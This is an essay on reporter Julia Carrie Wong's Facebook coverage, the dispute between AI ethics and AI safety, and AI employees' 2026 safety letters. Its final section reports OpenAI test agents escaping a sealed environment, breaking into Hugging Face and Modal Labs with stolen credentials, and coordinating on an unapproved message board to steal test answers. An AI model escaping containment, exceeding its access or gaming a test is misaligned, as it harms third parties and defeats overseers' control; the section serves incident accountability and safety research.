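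By that time Facebook had fired her. It said she had performed poorly because she spent too much time on her investigations, and she didn't really dispute that. "I was underperforming," she told Ortutay (2021) of the Associated Press in *Facebook whistleblower*. Managers had warned her around the start of 2020 to drop the political work or lose her job. When she left, she posted a memo of about 7,800 words to colleagues, and BuzzFeed News published parts of it over her objections.

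Wong had known Zhang for some time and had agreed to wait until after the 2020 election, when Zhang planned to leave. "When everything else had failed, I called Julia," Zhang told Columbia Journalism Review for *A tale of two Facebook leaks* (2021). The series began on 12 April 2021. Its five articles covered Honduras, Azerbaijan, a network supporting an Indian member of parliament, an American political consultancy that deceived voters, and how Facebook decided which countries to deal with first.

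Wong had seen internal documents on about 30 cases in 25 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *Whistleblower says Facebook allows global politicians to manipulate the platform* (2021). She concluded that Facebook had let serious abuse continue in poor, small and non-Western countries while prioritizing cases that affected rich countries or attracted press attention. Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible, had told Zhang in 2019 that there were "literally hundreds or thousands of types of abuse" and that the company had to work down the list.

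Facebook replied that it "fundamentally" disagreed with Zhang's account of its priorities. It said that it had specialized teams for this work and had taken down more than 150 networks, about half of them domestic operations in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Zhang compared this answer to telling your spouse that you always prioritize the dishes when asked whether you washed them yesterday. Ortutay noted that Facebook did not dispute Zhang's facts. Tesla had been able to dismiss its workers' stories as anecdotes, but Facebook could hardly do that with its own documents. The takedowns show that Facebook acted outside the West, but not how long it waited, which was Zhang's complaint.

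Zhang found these cases by searching on her own, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of abuse in any country or Facebook's average response time. She may have caused some of the delay, because she often decided alone what to pursue and admitted that she sometimes waited too long.

Zhang's testimony suggests two reasons for the pattern besides indifference to poor countries. First, Facebook mostly acted on complaints from outsiders such as journalists, campaigners and intelligence agencies. Countries with fewer independent institutions sent fewer complaints, and the government of Azerbaijan would not report its own staff. Second, the people who enforced the rules also had to maintain good relations with governments, so Zhang found that fake accounts were often easier to remove when they had no direct link to a politician. Both explanations are compatible with Wong's conclusion but would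 call for different remedies. More staff would help with the first problem, while the second would require separating enforcement from lobbying, as Zhang recommended.

When the committee's chair suggested that Facebook might have tolerated the fake activity because it increased use of the site, she answered that the activity was far too small a share of the total to matter. She also did not think Facebook was simply bad for democracy in these countries. Azerbaijan's opposition leader, Ali Karimli, had responded to her disclosures by thanking the company for giving his side a voice and then suggesting that it hire someone who spoke Azeri.

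The series was only partly about AI, since people could run the fake Pages by hand. But Zhang told the committee that Facebook moderated most content with AI, which can recognize hate speech only in languages it has training data for. Countries whose languages the company neglects therefore also get weaker automated protection.

### Why Frances Haugen's leak drew more attention

Frances Haugen, another former Facebook employee, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* in October 2021. She then testified at a Senate hearing, which people watched around the world, according to The Conversationalist (2021). Wong's series had received some attention six months earlier, but far less than Haugen did.

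In her interview with Columbia Journalism Review, Wong attributed much of the difference to preparation. Haugen had a publicist who had worked for Barack Obama and lawyers from a nonprofit, and after the Journal's articles she shared her files with a group of 18 news outlets. Zhang had done everything herself. "It's kind of obvious that the playing field was not level," Wong said, though she praised the skill of Haugen's team. The magazine added that Haugen was white and at ease with publicity. Zhang, a transgender woman whose parents came from China, described herself as neither photogenic nor comfortable with attention.

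Wong also thought the subject mattered. American senators of both parties could easily take up harm to teenage girls on Instagram, but not Honduras. She pointed out that one of the Journal's articles dealt with human trafficking and violence abroad, "but that's not the story that got the congressional hearing". This is her best evidence, because the articles came from the same leak and had the same publicity behind them, so publicity alone can't explain why one got the hearing. She considered American politicians, the public and the press "complicit" in the preference for wealthy, English-speaking countries that her series had found at Facebook.

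Zhang herself testified to the UK Parliament. *Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang testifies to UK Parliament* (Hendrix, 2021) introduced her as the former employee who had told Wong about political manipulation on the platform. Wong was still uneasy about seeing Zhang become a minor character in Haugen's story. She said this made it seem that more and more whistleblowers were coming forward, when that "hasn't actually happened yet", and she expected Facebook to use any exaggeration to discredit the press.

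### Leaving the beat

On 28 April 2021, sixteen days after the Zhang series began, Roush (2021) reported in *Guardian reporter Wong leaves tech beat* that Wong was moving to other subjects at the paper. She wrote on Twitter that she was "very excited to start covering *other things*" and grateful to the Guardian for letting her make the change. Her announcement gave no reason for the move and did not connect it to the harassment, which Sullivan's column had covered the month before.

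## Since 2021: her emphasis and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Wong has made no known public statement about whether AI could cause human extinction. She left the technology beat nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and about two years before two open letters brought existential risk into general news coverage. So as a technology reporter, she never had to choose between covering that risk and covering the harm chatbots were already causing.

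Her later work came closest to the subject in the spring of 2025. In April she wrote an essay about how the Christian right was recasting empathy as a threat to civilization. *MAGA’s ‘war on empathy’ might not be original, but it is dangerous* (Cameron and Jones Square, 2025) cites the essay in discussing Elon Musk, who had called empathy "the fundamental weakness of western civilization". In May she talked about Musk on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. According to The Nation's *The Roots of Elon Musk’s War on Empathy* (2025), the conversation also covered longtermism, the view that decisions should be based mainly on their effects on the far future.

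The episode's description doesn't give her opinion of longtermism. The podcast is critical of the technology industry, so praise would be surprising, but even hostility wouldn't show whether she fears AI, because people can reject longtermism and still fear it. Häggström accepts the core longtermist argument for AI safety but has lost enthusiasm for using it in public. He thinks it is simpler to point out that AI might kill people alive today. Wong covers the same subjects as AI ethics and uses many of the same sources, but she could still hold any opinion about long-term risk.

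### The case for putting present-day harms first

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that politicians in the White House and Downing Street had been discussing existential risk by the time Britain held a summit on AI safety in November 2023. Many people in AI ethics thought the subject was taking attention from damage that was already happening. Jecker (2024) argued that it diverted people from asking how fairly societies share AI's risks and benefits.

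Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, make the case in more detail. They say the group takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to how longtermists compare those risks with others. The comparison uses an expected value:

expected lives saved = reduction in the probability of extinction × lives at stake

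If a trillion future lives are at stake, a measure that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million counts as saving a million people, more than almost any hospital or labor law could save. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probability is a personal judgment, since nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction as they can with coin flips. They also argue that the calculation can't account for rights, because a benefit to one person doesn't make up for violating the rights of another.

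They also object that the method favors dangers with short, easily modeled causal chains. Their example of a longer chain is that human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with an existential threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended), but that longtermists give it far less attention.

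The objection to multiplying by future lives is a good argument against longtermism but a weaker one against AI safety. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1 percent probability of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths even without counting future lives. The 1 percent is a guess, but any probability low enough to ignore would also be a guess.

Müller and Spielkamp also say that worrying about extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. Later events have made this less convincing. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Officials were reacting to what the models could do, not to a theory of extinction, but their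 decisions show that fear of powerful AI can cost a company sales.

Wong had covered Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who went further than AlgorithmWatch. In 2024 Gebru and Émile Torres published a history of the futurist movements, including longtermism, that they associate with the pursuit of superhuman AI. Torres concludes that AI safety has the same roots as accelerationism, which favors developing AI as fast as possible, and that safety researchers would join the race as soon as they thought they could control the result. Häggström concedes there are some signs of this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement about the risk of extinction and kept building more powerful systems.

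He rejects the rest of the argument and accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting misleadingly. They quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that superhuman AI was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but cut the end of the sentence, where Hinton said that people also needed to confront those problems urgently. In any case, a movement's history can explain why its members worry about something without showing whether they are right to. The behavior of the three company heads is better material for a reporter like Wong, who could compare what they signed with what they did.

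### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Safety researchers often reply that attention to their subject doesn't have to come at the expense of AI ethics. Häggström sets this out with two neighboring fields that draw on a common pool of attention. If E is the attention that ethics gets, S the attention that safety gets and T the total, then:

change in E = change in T − change in S

If the total attention paid to AI ethics and AI safety is fixed, any attention safety gains comes from ethics. But alarm about extinction may get more people interested in AI's effects on society generally, and if total attention grows by more than attention to safety does, ethics gets more attention too.

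A reporter's working hours are nearly fixed, so the time Wong spent on Sophie Zhang's documents was not available for superintelligence. Public concern is more flexible, because people can start to worry about one thing without worrying less about another.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from current harms. For this to be right, hype must have increased, the talk must have caused the increase, and the hype must have reduced attention to current harms. The second step is doubtful, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear.

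The same problem affects one of the first attempts to measure distraction. In 2023 Erich Grunewald looked at several indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics after that spring's publicity about extinction. Häggström reports that they rose substantially during the rest of the year. That counts against the idea that the total attention and resources available are simply fixed, but ChatGPT was making everything about AI more prominent, so ethics might have gained even more without the talk of extinction. Daniel Friedrich avoided this difficulty the same year with an experiment in which people who first encountered AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems.

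Hoes and Gilardi ran much larger experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), recruiting 10,800 people online between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the New York Times.

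Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines affected these ratings. The adjusted P value is, roughly, the probability of getting an effect that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

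| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
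| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven effects on those ratings are positive, though most are too uncertain to mean much. The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That fall is consistent with distraction, but it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. They also found that people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

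*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post from the safety side, takes the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the study measured people's opinions after they read five headlines, while the claim is often about money and laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulation an open question. Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research. The figure shows the foundation's preference, but not that AI ethics would otherwise have received the money.

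There is also some evidence that stories about ordinary harms are better at getting people involved than warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, reporting like Wong's may do more than another warning about superintelligence to get the public to demand control over AI companies.

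*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage existing AI does could also worsen other existential risks, even if nobody ever builds an AI that escapes control. Wong's Facebook stories fit this argument fairly well, because a government that can fake public support is harder to hold to account and may therefore handle a dangerous technology badly. The paper offers possible mechanisms but leaves their likelihood to later research.

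### AI company employees and the safety cause

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next. The signatories warned that AI systems might soon take over designing their successors and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing this down, but did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

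Employees were acting collectively, as workers in Wong's labor stories had, but to promote AI safety. Their position was very different from that of Tesla's factory workers or Apple's security guards. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement made no allegation against any employer, so a reporter can learn little from it about what goes on inside the companies.

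The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter, 267 people, signed anonymously. Some may have feared consequences at work even though their bosses had signed, but the list doesn't include reasons.

Wong would usually ask whether the executives who signed were already free to do what they were asking for. According to the statement, competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Experts told Nolan much the same, adding that companies wanted a neutral body to verify that rivals were slowing down too. This is a reasonable account of the incentives, but it is also convenient for the executives, because it lets them support a slowdown without slowing down their own companies.

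TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports on another employee letter, in which nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on how it could use their AI. Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk. Surveillance is a standard concern of AI ethics, while autonomous weapons worry people in both AI ethics and AI safety.

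California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes protections for employees who raise safety concerns at companies developing the most advanced AI. Reporters could benefit indirectly, because an official complaint leaves a record. But protection for reporting a danger to the authorities doesn't necessarily cover giving internal documents to a journalist, as Zhang did.

### The Hugging Face break-in

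A week before "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into at least two other companies. These were Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In Nolan's account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that it had sealed off from the internet. The agents escaped through an unknown flaw, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

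Loss of control, the central concern of AI safety, had therefore harmed an identifiable victim. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI laws called such behavior "a warning shot to us all". The attack was still far from an existential catastrophe, since the agents were trying to do better on a test and Hugging Face contained it without outside help.

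Accountability reporting is well suited to parts of this story. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so a reporter would ask why OpenAI's monitoring had not made the connection sooner. OpenAI also had a written policy that it would pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts thought this episode might have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its own training. A reporter could judge OpenAI by that policy, as Wong had judged Facebook by its announced rule on hate groups.

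Company statements also need close reading. OpenAI said "no models planned for upcoming release" had taken part. One of the two models involved was an internal prototype, but the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released.

The research group METR later sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them was Ajeya Cotra, author of the 2020 forecast about powerful AI. OpenAI had said the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. The investigators' report describes the agents coordinating the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

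METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Logs kept by the companies themselves could go wrong, as Tesla's injury logs suggest, because each company decides which events to include. As with injuries, it is hard to tell from a count of incidents whether agents are becoming safer unless the company also publishes how many hours the agents ran.

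A labor reporter's methods would be less help with the agents themselves. Wong's sources knew what had happened to them or what their managers had told them, but an OpenAI employee may have no idea why an agent attacked another company. Her stories also usually involved a person's decision, such as a manager ignoring a complaint. An AI can acquire a harmful goal in training without anyone choosing it, and a company may follow all its own rules and still miss the problem.

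The methods also depend on harm that has already happened. Wong could report on Tesla after workers were hurt, and she could use the injury logs to check whether the factory was unusually dangerous. A reporter covering a catastrophe that has never occurred has no injured people to interview and no injury rate to calculate, and so has to rely on tests, near misses and the arguments of experts who disagree.
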